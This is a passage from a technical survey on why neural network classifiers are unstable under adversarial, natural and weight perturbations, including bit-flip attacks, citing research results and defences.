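Fawzi and colleagues constructed a task that suggests why training would produce a classifier that depends on so many faint signals. Every image contains either a vertical or a horizontal line. Images with a vertical line are also very slightly brighter than neutral overall, and those with a horizontal line are very slightly darker. A linear classifier that adds up all the pixels labels every image correctly, but it responds only to the brightness. In an example with four pixels, where the brightness differs from neutral by 0.05 per pixel, a change of Euclidean length 0.1 flips its label. No accurate linear classifier for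 this task requires a larger change. A quadratic classifier that responds to the line is just as accurate, so accuracy alone gives no reason to choose it, even though flipping its label takes a change of 0.71.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary photographs also contain such patterns. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. For two classes coded as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning that the feature correlates with the correct label. It is robust if the average of y·f(x + δ) is still positive when an adversary chooses the worst allowed change δ for each image. Networks learn useful features that are not robust because they improve accuracy, but a small chosen change to the image can make these features indicate the wrong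 class.

In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", researchers picked a random class for each CIFAR-10 training image, altered the image slightly until a trained network assigned it that class, and stored it under the new label. Most of the resulting collection looks mislabeled to a person. A new network trained only on this collection correctly labeled 63.3 percent of ordinary test images, compared with about 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent for a network trained on the original collection.

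In a harder version, the researchers changed the labels by a fixed rule, for example labeling every altered image of a dog "cat". Everything a person could see in the training images was now consistently paired with the wrong label. A network trained on these images still labeled 43.7 percent of the ordinary images correctly.

This is the best evidence for separating the two explanations. If the harmful directions were accidents of one network's weights, a second network could not learn anything about real images from them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that a little visible information may leak into the experiment with random labels. This leak cannot explain the result with the fixed rule, because visible information would have lowered the score there.

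The experiment does not show that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit non-robust features and from which a network cannot learn to classify ordinary images. The two explanations are partly compatible. The linear argument explains how a thousand small changes add up, and faint but predictive patterns would explain why training gives weight to so many inputs.

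Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, objected that a pattern can help with one kind of training and be useless for others. Using a related procedure from Ilyas and colleagues, they made one collection of images with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones. They trained networks on each collection in four ways, one with labels and three without. They then measured how accurately a simple classifier could use what each network had learned to label images, as a percentage of the accuracy obtained with the original images. These are two of the results for Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

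| Training method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 88% | 65% |
| Without labels, by removing noise from images | 86% | 14% |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that depend on the training method. Their results weaken the idea that networks find real structure that people miss in images. But a shortcut that predicts labels is still enough to make an ordinary classifier unstable. Li and colleagues also found that networks trained on the robust collection had little resistance to stronger searches for errors. That casts doubt on another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which ordinary training on such a collection appeared to produce a robust network.

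### Interference between features

More recent work looks for the cause in how networks store features internally. A layer with 20 units can represent 100 features if each feature has its own direction and the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, reading off feature j gives

aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ) over all other features i.

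The dot product vᵢ · vⱼ measures the overlap between two directions, and the sum is interference. Interference is usually small because an ordinary image activates few features, but a chosen change can activate many features slightly. If 100 other features each overlap feature j by 0.1, activating each by 0.05 adds 0.5 to the reading. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear case, with features in place of pixels.

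In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this with small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. They controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often each feature was present. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, except when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Training the networks on worst-case perturbations reduced superposition. In the image network ResNet-18, they could measure superposition only indirectly and could not control it. ResNet-18 networks trained to resist perturbations showed signs of less superposition, but this does not establish that superposition had made the others unstable.

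They also explain the relabeling experiment differently. In their view, adversarial changes activate interfering combinations of useful features, so a new network can learn from these changes even if the images contain no separate class of non-robust features.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) trained networks to identify which of several groups of numbers had the largest sum. The inputs passed through a narrow layer, which forced the classes to overlap. The researchers used the weights to calculate the most harmful direction in which to change each input, then compared it with the direction that a standard search found. The agreement was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Because these networks were linear,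 a good search should find the calculated direction, so the agreement mainly confirms that the calculation was correct.

The networks' instability is itself the more important result. The correct answer was always the group with the largest sum, and the researchers counted a flip only if the correct answer stayed the same. The data contained no hidden pattern like the faint brightness in the line images. Superposition is therefore sufficient to cause instability, although Stevinson and colleagues do not claim that it is necessary. They also found the predicted structure in adversarial changes to real photographs, using networks with a narrow layer before the output.

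*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects superposition to non-robust features. Its experiments used artificial data in which the researchers chose which features were robust. Training on worst-case perturbations made the network drop exactly the non-robust features, and a network with fewer features to store needs less superposition. The fall in superposition that Gorton and Lewis observed may therefore be partly a side effect of dropping non-robust features, rather than the cause of the improved stability.

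### One change, many images and many networks

In a linear classifier, the most harmful change depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input with a given label. In the example with 1,000 inputs, the same small changes lower the margin of every "car" by 4 and flip those whose margin was below 4. A change that flips the labels of most images in a collection is called a universal perturbation. Sutton and colleagues note that researchers have found such perturbations for many tasks and kinds of network.

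The gradient of a deep network varies from image to image, so a single change need not flip the classification of every image. It can flip many if the boundary has a similar orientation near them. Sutton and colleagues prove a version of this for two classes with a flat boundary. If a change pushes one example past the boundary by more than some fixed distance, the probability that it also flips another example of the same class approaches 1 as the input dimension grows. This is because, in high dimensions, almost all examples of a class lie at nearly the same distance from the boundary.

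A change chosen to flip the label in one network often flips it in another, which researchers call transfer. Suppose a second linear classifier also has 1,000 weights of ±0.1 and a margin of 3 on the same input, and 700 of its weights have the same sign as in the first. The chosen change of 0.04 lowers the second margin by 0.04 × 0.1 × (700 − 300) = 1.6, which is not enough to flip the label. A change of 0.08 in the same direction lowers the margin by 3.2 and flips the label.

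Szegedy and colleagues found a similar effect of size in real networks. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Changes just large enough to fool a network trained on one half, about 0.06 per pixel, caused a network of the same design trained on the other half to misclassify 5.9 percent of images. Random noise of the same size caused an error rate of 2.4 percent. When they enlarged the chosen changes to 0.1 per pixel, the error rate rose to 43 percent, compared with 2.7 percent for random noise of that size.

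Goodfellow and colleagues explain transfer by the similarity of the weights that networks learn for the same task. They made adversarial examples for a deep network and gave them to a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6 percent of the time. A radial basis function network, which is much less linear, agreed with the deep network in 54.3 percent of such cases. Goodfellow and colleagues accept that linear behavior explains only part of transfer.

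Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to shared non-robust features. They trained five kinds of network on the images relabeled by the fixed rule. The kinds that learned most from these images were also the most vulnerable to adversarial examples made with the network used to alter the images. Superposition also predicts transfer, and in the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, the success rate of transferred changes rose from 5 to 98 percent as the networks' internal arrangements of features became more alike.

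We therefore cannot use transfer alone to choose between the three explanations, since all of them predict it when networks learn similar things. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples hardly transferred between networks trained by different methods, which also fits all three. An attacker whose own network is similar to a vehicle's may be able to use it to design an altered road sign that the vehicle misclassifies, without ever seeing the vehicle's weights.

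## Ordinary changes to the input that nobody designed

A network may be unstable even in ordinary use, when nobody is searching for a harmful change. Random noise rarely flips a label, but cameras, compression programs and small movements change many neighboring pixels together, so their effect can be quite different. Researchers measure this effect by comparing the labels that a network gives to pictures a person would call the same.

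### One picture, five phones

For *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2021), Cidon, Pergament and colleagues mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a room with light-blocking curtains. The screen showed 1,537 pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks, and an app made all five phones photograph each one. The researchers then ran the same network, MobileNetV2 with fixed weights, on all the photos.

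A picture counts as unstable if the network labels the photo from at least one phone correctly and the photo from at least one other phone clearly incorrectly. Between 14 and 17 percent of the pictures were unstable. The share whose label changed in any way is at least as high, because two different wrong labels do not count as instability. Photos from a single phone also got different labels, though much less often. A Samsung Galaxy S10 took two photos of a water bottle one second apart without anyone touching it, and the network labeled one "bubble" and the other "water bottle".

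To find the causes, the researchers ran separate experiments in which they varied one thing at a time.

| What varied | Accuracy | Unstable pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 59–64% | 14–17% |
| JPEG quality (100, 85 or 50) | 54.0–54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP or HEIF) | 53.9–55.2% | 9.7% |
| Software that turns sensor data into a picture | 50.0% and 54.8% | 14.1% |
| Processor and operating system, given the same files | not reported | 0.6% |

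These percentages cannot be added together, because the same picture can change class in several experiments. The 14.1 percent figure is also indirect. Every phone has an image signal processor that corrects colors and removes noise, but the researchers could not get full access to it on any phone, so they used two desktop programs, ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop, as stand-ins.

The 0.6 percent came from two phones that decoded JPEG files differently from the other three. With PNG files, all five phones agreed on every label, so rounding differences between processors changed no labels in this test. When the researchers converted raw images from the iPhone and the Samsung phone in the same way, instability fell by only 11.5 percent in relative terms. Much of the difference between the phones must therefore arise before the camera outputs the raw image.

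For most unstable pictures, the network had low confidence in both its correct and its incorrect labels, as expected for inputs near a decision boundary. But for a noticeable group of pictures, it had very high confidence on one phone and low confidence on another.

### Why accuracy hid the disagreement

Accuracy hides instability because errors in opposite directions cancel. A developer who tested each phone separately would have found accuracies within five points of each other and probably missed the instability. If the network is right about a fraction a of the pictures only on the first phone, and about a fraction b only on the second, its accuracy on the two phones differs by a − b, but its instability is a + b. For the two desktop programs, the difference in accuracy was 4.8 points and the instability was 14.1 percent, so the network classified roughly 9 percent of the pictures correctly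 only after ImageMagick had converted them, and about 5 percent only after Photoshop had.

When a small change to the inputs makes some answers wrong and others right, the two effects can almost cancel out in the overall accuracy. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model (a network that answers questions about pictures), on 27,944 slightly shifted copies of pictures. 694 answers went from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right, so correctness changed in 4.7 percent of the copies, but accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points.

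Larger changes mostly turn right answers wrong, so the loss of accuracy reflects the number of changed answers better than it does for small changes. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested vision-language models on altered pictures and found that drastic changes, such as turning a picture upside down, turned 12.3 percent of answers from right to wrong and only 1.6 percent from wrong to right. Mild changes turned no more than about 2 percent from right to wrong. This kind of test goes back to 2019, when Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed testing image classifiers on noise, blur, contrast changes and compression at graded strengths. Such benchmarks help measure how much damage a network can tolerate, but a small loss of accuracy at the mildest strength doesn't show that few labels changed.

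*Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016) was one of the first studies to show that small everyday changes can make a network misclassify images. Compressing ImageNet photographs to JPEG quality 50 lowered the network's accuracy from 77.8 to 75.1 percent. The predicted label therefore changed for at least 2.7 percent of the photographs, and possibly for more.

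Zheng and colleagues also took the list of numbers that a network computed to represent each of 650,000 pictures and compared it with the list for a compressed copy of the same picture. In 24 percent of the pairs, the two lists were at least 0.1 apart, and some copies were as far from their originals as unrelated pictures were from each other. Shrinking pictures to thumbnails or cropping them by ten pixels also made the network slightly worse at ranking pictures by similarity.

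### One pixel to the side

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested how one-pixel shifts affect six publicly available networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In one test, they cropped a random square from each photograph, then cropped a second square one pixel away diagonally. The label changed for 5 to 14 percent of the photographs, depending on the network. In another test, they shrank each photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, and the label changed for 11 to 29 percent. They applied the same shift to every photograph and did not search for shifts that would change the label.

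The result is surprising because designers chose convolutions partly to make networks insensitive to position. A convolution applies the same small detector across the whole picture, so when the picture shifts, the grid of responses shifts with it and the sum of the responses stays the same. Many networks sum their last grid of responses before computing the scores.

The argument fails because most networks also subsample, meaning some layers keep only every second response in each direction. Suppose a detector for ears responds along one row of a picture, and the next layer keeps only the even positions.

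| Detector | Responses at positions 3, 4, 5, 6 | Sum of all | Sum of even positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, ear at 4 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sharp, ear at 5 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Broad, ear at 4 | ½, 1, ½, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Broad, ear at 5 | 0, ½, 1, ½ | 2 | 1 |

With the sharp detector, a one-pixel shift removes the ear from the later layers' input. The broad detector spreads its response over several positions, so the ear still contributes to the sum. Azulay and Weiss prove that the sum does not depend on the shift if the sampling frequency is at least twice the highest frequency in the responses. This is the classical condition for recording a signal without loss, and networks that learn sharp detectors violate it.

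Repeated subsampling makes the problem worse. In InceptionResNetV2, the last grid keeps only one position in 60 in each direction, so the output is guaranteed to stay the same only when the picture moves by a multiple of 60 pixels both ways, or one shift in 3,600. The measurements fit this explanation. When the researchers trained simple classifiers on the outputs of early layers, a one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5 percent of the labels, and the percentage was higher for deeper layers.

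Networks usually train on randomly placed crops, which could in principle teach them to ignore shifts even though their architecture doesn't ensure it. Azulay and Weiss argue that networks learn this only for pictures that closely resemble their training examples. That would explain why predictions changed more often for photographs on a black background.

### Neighboring video frames

A moving camera constantly produces small changes in the image. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) took one frame from each of 3,139 videos, plus up to ten frames before it and ten after (about 0.3 seconds each way). Four people reviewed the neighboring frames and removed those that looked different from the chosen frame, for example because of fast motion or blur.

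The researchers first scored 45 networks on the single frames. They then counted a set of frames as correct only if the network labeled every frame correctly. Median accuracy fell by 16 points on one collection of videos and 10 on the other. Three object detectors, which also have to outline the object, lost 12 to 16 points on a standard score. Part of that loss came from misplaced outlines.

This method picks the worst of about 20 frames, so the drop is much larger than the chance that a label changes from one frame to the next. Shankar and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a loss of about 3 percent for frames up to 0.3 seconds away, even with dissimilar frames left in. The relevant figure depends on whether the software acts on every frame or combines frames over time, as tracking software does.

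### Has the effect shrunk?

Many current systems rely on encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other software to use. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested two encoders pretrained on very large image collections, OpenCLIP and DINOv2. They moved a crop by one pixel within a slightly larger photograph, which imitates a tiny turn of the camera. The table shows the share of labels that changed under a random one-pixel shift and under the most harmful one.

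| Network | Random shift | Most harmful shift |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| AFC, redesigned to ignore cyclic shifts | 1.0% | 2.7% |

DINOv2 was about twice as stable as ResNet-50, an older network, but OpenCLIP was no more stable than ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network that Shifman and Weiss do not list among their examples of large-scale pretraining, did as well as DINOv2. Training on a huge dataset therefore does not guarantee stability, and it may not be the reason DINOv2 was more stable. AFC's design guarantees the same output under a cyclic shift, in which pixels that leave one side of the picture reappear on the other. The guarantee does not cover the movement of a real camera, which brings new pixels into view.

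The paper's more alarming figure is that in about 40 percent of photographs, the most harmful one-pixel shift changed which of 1,300 other pictures of the same class the encoder represented as most similar. This figure does not measure how often the label changed.

Vision-language models show the effect too. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, asked two commercial models questions about 560 pictures and applied cyclic shifts of up to 16 pixels. GPT-4o changed 8 percent of its answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed 7 percent. At least one shift changed GPT-4o's answer for 19 percent of the pictures and Gemini's for 17 percent. In one example, an open model was asked whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies, and moving the picture by two pixels changed its answer from "yes" to "no". The model's probability for "yes" varied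 widely from shift to shift, so this was not simply a small change across the 50 percent mark.

Wani and colleagues got similar figures from the newer Qwen3-VL-2B, where 6.2 percent of answers changed and 16.8 percent of pictures had at least one changed answer. Larger models were no more stable. In the Gemma-3 family, going from 4 to 12 billion weights raised accuracy from 47 to 53 percent, but also raised the share of pictures with at least one changed answer from 47 to 67 percent. The last two figures include rotations and misleading text written across the picture, so they overstate the effect of small changes.

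*Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent comparison and includes two frontier models released in 2026. The researchers used physics questions with pictures and made 15 random changes to each picture's exposure, brightening or darkening it by about half a stop. They counted the questions for which at least one change altered the answer.

| Model | Accuracy on original pictures | Questions with a changed answer |
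|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

A question counts as flipped whether one change or all 15 altered its answer, so the rate per change could be from 0.6 to 9.6 percent for GPT-5.5 and from 1.4 to 21.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. Some of these flips may also be due to nondeterminism. Jung and colleagues ran the two open models, Qwen and Gemma, on their own machines with deterministic settings, and repeating one complete experiment reproduced all 1,040 answers exactly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 run on their makers' servers, where the same question can get different answers.

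These models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a small difference has more chances to grow. In one case, the texts for two nearly identical pictures matched word for word until one continued with "a new task" and the other with "another task", and they ended with different answers. The texts usually split where no next word was clearly the most likely. At 93 percent of the splits, the probabilities of the two most likely next words differed by less than 0.3, compared with 12 percent of other positions.

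The effect has shrunk in some of the best models but has not disappeared. The tests differ too much in their tasks and input changes to give a precise trend.

### Is it only distribution shift?

Most of these networks were trained on photographs from the web. Phone photos, video frames and pictures on black backgrounds are less like those photographs, so perhaps the networks classify such pictures poorly in general, and the small change causes few of the errors.

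Unfamiliar pictures make labels less stable. In tests by Azulay and Weiss, labels flipped two to three times as often with pictures on a black background as with ordinary crops. But labels also flipped between two crops of the same photograph. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain those flips, because networks train on such crops and neither crop is less familiar than the other.

Shankar and colleagues tested the objection more directly by training a ResNet-50 further on frames from the same video collections. On the first collection, its accuracy on single frames rose from 67.5 to 80.8 percent, but the drop in accuracy on the worst frames stayed at about 15 points. On the second, the drop shrank from 13.2 to 9.4 points. After Cidon and colleagues trained MobileNetV2 further on photos from the Samsung phone, about 7 percent of the pictures were still unstable between that phone and the iPhone.

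Distribution shift therefore accounts for part of the effect, and for more of it in some collections than in others. It may place more pictures near a decision boundary, but a small change is still needed to move one of them across.

### How small the changes really are

Whether these changes count as small depends on the measure. Few stay within the common limit of 8/255 per pixel, about 3 percent of the brightness range.

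| Change | Effect on the pixels | What a person notices |
|---|---|---|
| Two photos from one phone, a second apart | More than 5 percent at some edges | Nothing |
| Shift by one pixel | Up to the full range at a sharp edge, almost nothing in smooth areas | Nothing |
| Half a stop of exposure | About 20 of 256 levels or more for a medium gray | A slightly lighter or darker picture |
| Another phone, or a neighboring video frame | Large at many pixels | Different colors, sharpness or pose |
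| Fog, darkness or an object in the way | Large across much of the picture | A scene that is harder to make out |

A certificate for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel would cover none of the changes in this table. The repeated photos and the one-pixel shifts are the clearest evidence that instability occurs without an adversary, because a person cannot tell the two pictures in each pair apart. Changes of exposure, phone or video frame are also good evidence, because the object remains easy to recognize. But a person might also miss an object in fog or behind an obstacle, so a missed detection there could be an ordinary error.

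Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, studied such larger changes at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 miles per hour and ran five object detectors on the camera images. At each distance, they averaged the probabilities the detectors gave to the stop sign and used the standard deviation to measure disagreement. The perception system passed if the average reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 meters from the sign, its stopping distance on dry asphalt, and then stayed above 0.75. The first set of 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. A second set of 1,056 used harsher conditions.

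The detectors passed in many scenarios. Fog and a low sun impaired detection the most, and their effect grew with distance from the sign, probably because a distant sign covers fewer pixels. In one clear-weather run, a parked ambulance hid part of the sign. The average probability was close to zero at 25.55 meters and exceeded 0.75 only within 13.55 meters. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers those 12 meters in about 0.9 seconds.

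The standard deviation compares five detectors on one image, so it does not measure whether a single detector changes its output between two similar images. It can also be low when all five detectors fail. In a road test at 25 miles per hour, with a person standing partly in front of the stop sign, the detectors all missed the sign until the car was 19 meters away, which was its stopping distance.

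A second road test came closer to showing instability. The car started at 10 miles per hour, and a person again partly hid the sign. The average probability stayed high for more than 15 meters, dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 about 10 meters from the sign, and rose above 0.75 again at about 7 meters. The driver had slowed to around 5 miles per hour during the approach, so consecutive frames were probably very similar, although the view past the person was also changing.

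## Small changes to the weights

The last two sections covered changes to the image with the weights fixed. Stored weights also change after training, often because engineers alter them to make a network smaller or faster or to run it on different hardware.

| Cause | Effect on the stored weights |
|---|---|
| Rounding to fewer bits (quantization) | Every weight moves to the nearest of a few allowed values |
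| Pruning | Many weights, usually the smallest, become zero |
| Conversion to another software framework | The weights usually keep their values, but the new software may compute differently or round them as well |
| Analog hardware | Every weight fluctuates, because the chip stores it as a physical quantity such as electrical conductance |
| Memory fault | One or more stored bits flip by accident |
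| Tampering | Someone flips chosen bits |

### From the weights to the margin

Let m(x, θ) be the margin of input x. When the weights change by a small list of amounts η, the margin changes by approximately

η₁·∂m/∂θ₁ + η₂·∂m/∂θ₂ + … + ηₖ·∂m/∂θₖ.

The derivative ∂m/∂θᵢ is the rate at which the margin changes with weight i when everything else is fixed. If each weight can move by at most ε, the most harmful choice changes every weight by ε, opposite in sign to its derivative. The margin then falls by about ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives.

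In a linear classifier, each term of the margin is a product wᵢxᵢ. Its derivative with respect to the weight is the input, and vice versa, so weights and inputs play the same role. The earlier linear example had 1,000 inputs of 0.5, weights of ±0.1 and a margin of 3. Changing every input by 0.04 (8 percent), with the signs chosen to lower the margin, lowered it by 4. Changing every weight by 8 percent, or 0.008, in the same way also lowers it by 1,000 × 0.008 × 0.5 = 4. If the signs are random, the standard deviation of the shift is 0.13 in both cases.

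Pixel values are never negative, so the most harmful change here lowers all 1,000 weights by 0.008. This change also lowers the margin of every other "car" image, by more for bright images than for dark ones.

In a deep network, changing a weight alters the input to every later layer. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) proves a limit on how far the margin can fall when each weight in one layer moves by at most ε. The limit is the product of ε, the sum of all the signals entering the layer, and a factor for how much the later layers can amplify a change. For the last layer, it is 2ε times the sum of the signals. The toy classifier from the first section has two inputs of 1, so a shift of 0.025 can lower its margin by at most 2 × 0.025 × 2 = 0.1. This equals the whole margin, which agrees with the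 tie found there.

In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications*, Evans and Tanner (2026) calculated how small a change to the weights can flip a label. Suppose a layer receives a list of signals z, and its output has to move by d to flip the label. The smallest change to that layer's weights then has Euclidean length ‖d‖/‖z‖, so a layer that receives stronger signals needs a smaller change. This formula is exact, but it requires the later layers to be invertible near the input in question.

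Evans and Tanner also give a guarantee for any network and for changes to several layers at once. If the list of scores moves by at most L per unit of change in the weights, both measured by Euclidean length, no change shorter than m/(√2·L) can flip a correct label. In the toy classifier, L is √2 and the guarantee is 0.05. Shifting each of its four weights by 0.025 is a change of length exactly 0.05, so the guarantee can't be improved in this case. In their experiments with deeper networks, the guarantee and the exact formula gave results of the same order of magnitude.

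### One weight in 32 bits

These formulas assume small changes, but a single flipped bit can change a weight enormously. Frameworks commonly store a weight in 32 bits. One bit holds the sign s, eight hold an exponent e, and 23 hold a fraction k. The weight is

(−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + k/2²³).

A weight of 0.5 has a sign and fraction of 0 and an exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first bit of the exponent adds 128, so the exponent becomes 254 and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

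| Flipped bit | 0.5 becomes | 0.8 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 2.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 | 0.79999995 |

The number of flipped bits is a poor measure of how much the weights have changed. A flip in the lowest fraction bit is comparable to a rounding error, while a flip in the highest exponent bit can make the scores meaningless for almost any input.

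### Random flips and chosen flips

Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, flipped sign bits in 48 networks trained on ImageNet. In many of them, even 100,000 random flips (about 0.4 percent of the weights in ResNet-50) did little consistent harm. Some networks were much more fragile, and the paper lists 16 that lost at least half their accuracy after the same number of random flips.

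Chosen flips were far more damaging. Flipping two sign bits in ResNet-50 reduced its accuracy by 99.8 percent, from 80.4 percent to about 0.2 percent, which is close to chance for 1,000 classes. Choosing those two weights required one forward and one backward pass on random data. When the researchers chose weights only by size and position, without running the network, ResNet-50 lost only 6.6 percent of its accuracy after two flips and 52 percent after ten. With ten chosen flips, 43 of the 48 networks lost more than 60 percent of their accuracy. EfficientNet-B7 and ResNet-152 were among the exceptions, losing about a third or less, but larger networks were not consistently safer.

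In the linear example, random flips tend to cancel because flipping the sign of a weight of +0.1 lowers the margin by 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1, and flipping a weight of −0.1 raises it by the same amount. If only positive weights are flipped, it takes 31 flips to make the margin negative. If a single weight were 4 instead of 0.1, flipping it alone would lower the margin by 4, as much as the 8 percent change to all 1,000 weights.

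Large weights matter for the average error too. By the end of training, the slope of the average error with respect to each weight is close to zero, so the effect of a small change to a weight depends mainly on the curvature H, which measures how quickly the slope changes. A sign flip changes a weight θ by −2θ, and Galil and colleagues estimate that this raises the error by about 2θ²H, an increase that grows with the square of the weight. The estimate is rough because it assumes a small change, and flipping the sign of a large weight is not a small change.

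A weight's position in the network also matters. A convolution applies the same weight at every position in the image, so a flip in an early edge detector corrupts the edges everywhere, and every later layer works with the corrupted result. ShuffleNetV2 is a good test because its largest weights are in its late layers. The table shows how much its accuracy fell after flips to the largest weights in different parts of the network.

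| Layers searched for large weights | One flip | Two flips | Five flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.13% | 0.15% | 0.39% |
| First ten | 93.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Last ten | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

An additional flip can partly undo the damage from earlier ones. In MobileNetV3-Large, two flips reduced accuracy by 81 percent. When a third flip was in the same small grid of weights as the second, the drop was only 47 percent, because the errors from those two flips partly canceled. When the third flip was in a different grid, the drop was 94 percent.

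Size alone is an imperfect guide to which weights are sensitive. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) removed weights one at a time and ranked them by the loss of accuracy. At most about 25 percent of the most important tenth were also among the largest tenth. Some changes to the largest tenth reduced accuracy by 45 to 80 percent, compared with 3 to 7 percent for the same changes to randomly chosen weights, but about a third of these large weights hardly mattered. When they removed weights and retrained the network, the permanent damage came from removing weights in a narrow band around the largest 0.1 percent. These results fit the first-order formula, in which a large weight has little effect if its derivative is small.

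Because changes to a few weights cause most of the damage, protecting those weights can help. An error-correcting code stores extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair a flipped bit. Galil and colleagues simulated this protection against an older attack that searches for harmful flips step by step, allowing the attack up to ten flips.

| Network | Accuracy lost, no protection | About 0.001% of weights protected | About 1% protected |
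|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 93.9% | 39.1% | 1.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.3% | 40.5% | 0.2% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 44.3% |

In ResNet-50, 0.001 percent is about 250 weights. The protection was much less effective for MobileNet-V2, which has about 3 million weights. Choosing the right weights was essential, since protecting a random 20 percent of the sign bits barely helped in a separate test with 100,000 random flips.

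### Analog noise and training against it

Analog chips can run networks with less energy than digital ones, but circuit noise, manufacturing differences and slow drift disturb every weight. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) simulated these disturbances by adding random noise to each weight, scaled to the largest weight in the same filter. They also added noise during training so that the network would learn weights that still work when disturbed. These are some of the accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

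| Noise in training | No noise in use | 2% noise | 3% noise | 5% noise | 7% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 77.2% | 72.0% | 56.2% | 47.1% |
| 5% | 78.7% | 77.7% | 76.3% | 70.4% | 56.6% |
| 8% | 77.1% | 76.2% | 75.2% | 71.0% | 61.4% |

At every level of noise during use, the best network was one trained with more noise than that. The extra noise made the network fit its training images less closely but classify new ones better. When there was no noise during use, however, it lowered accuracy by about two points. At 7 percent noise, even the best network was 18 points less accurate than the ordinary network was without noise.

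Two differences probably explain why noise causes these losses when random changes of 7 or 8 percent hardly moved the margin in the linear example. First, noise scaled to the largest weight in a filter can be much larger than the filter's many smaller weights. Second, new noise enters at every layer of a deep network, and the next layer can amplify it.

Jacobson and colleagues also tested sharpness-aware minimization, a training method designed to find "flat" minima, where small changes to the weights in any direction barely change the error. At each step, the method moves the weights in the direction that raises the error fastest, computes the correction there, and applies it to the original weights. Networks trained this way did better under small noise than any network trained with random noise. The method did poorly for large noise because the moved weights often landed where the error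 had almost no slope to guide the next step. Training with random noise had the same problem to a lesser degree. Starting with small perturbations and gradually enlarging them improved both methods.

Tsai and colleagues took a third approach and added a term based on their worst-case limit to the training loss. This avoids having the training procedure and the adversary both change the weights, a problem that does not arise when the adversary changes the image.

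These experiments measured only average accuracy, so more labels may have changed than the losses suggest.

### Hardware faults in driving perception

Galil and colleagues also tested sign flips on networks that locate objects as well as label them. Flipping the sign of one chosen weight in Mask R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone reduced its average precision, a standard score between 0 and 1, from 0.38 to 0.01. In one photograph, a damaged network outlined a dog well but gave it the wrong class. Another missed the dog and mistakenly detected a bird on its tail.

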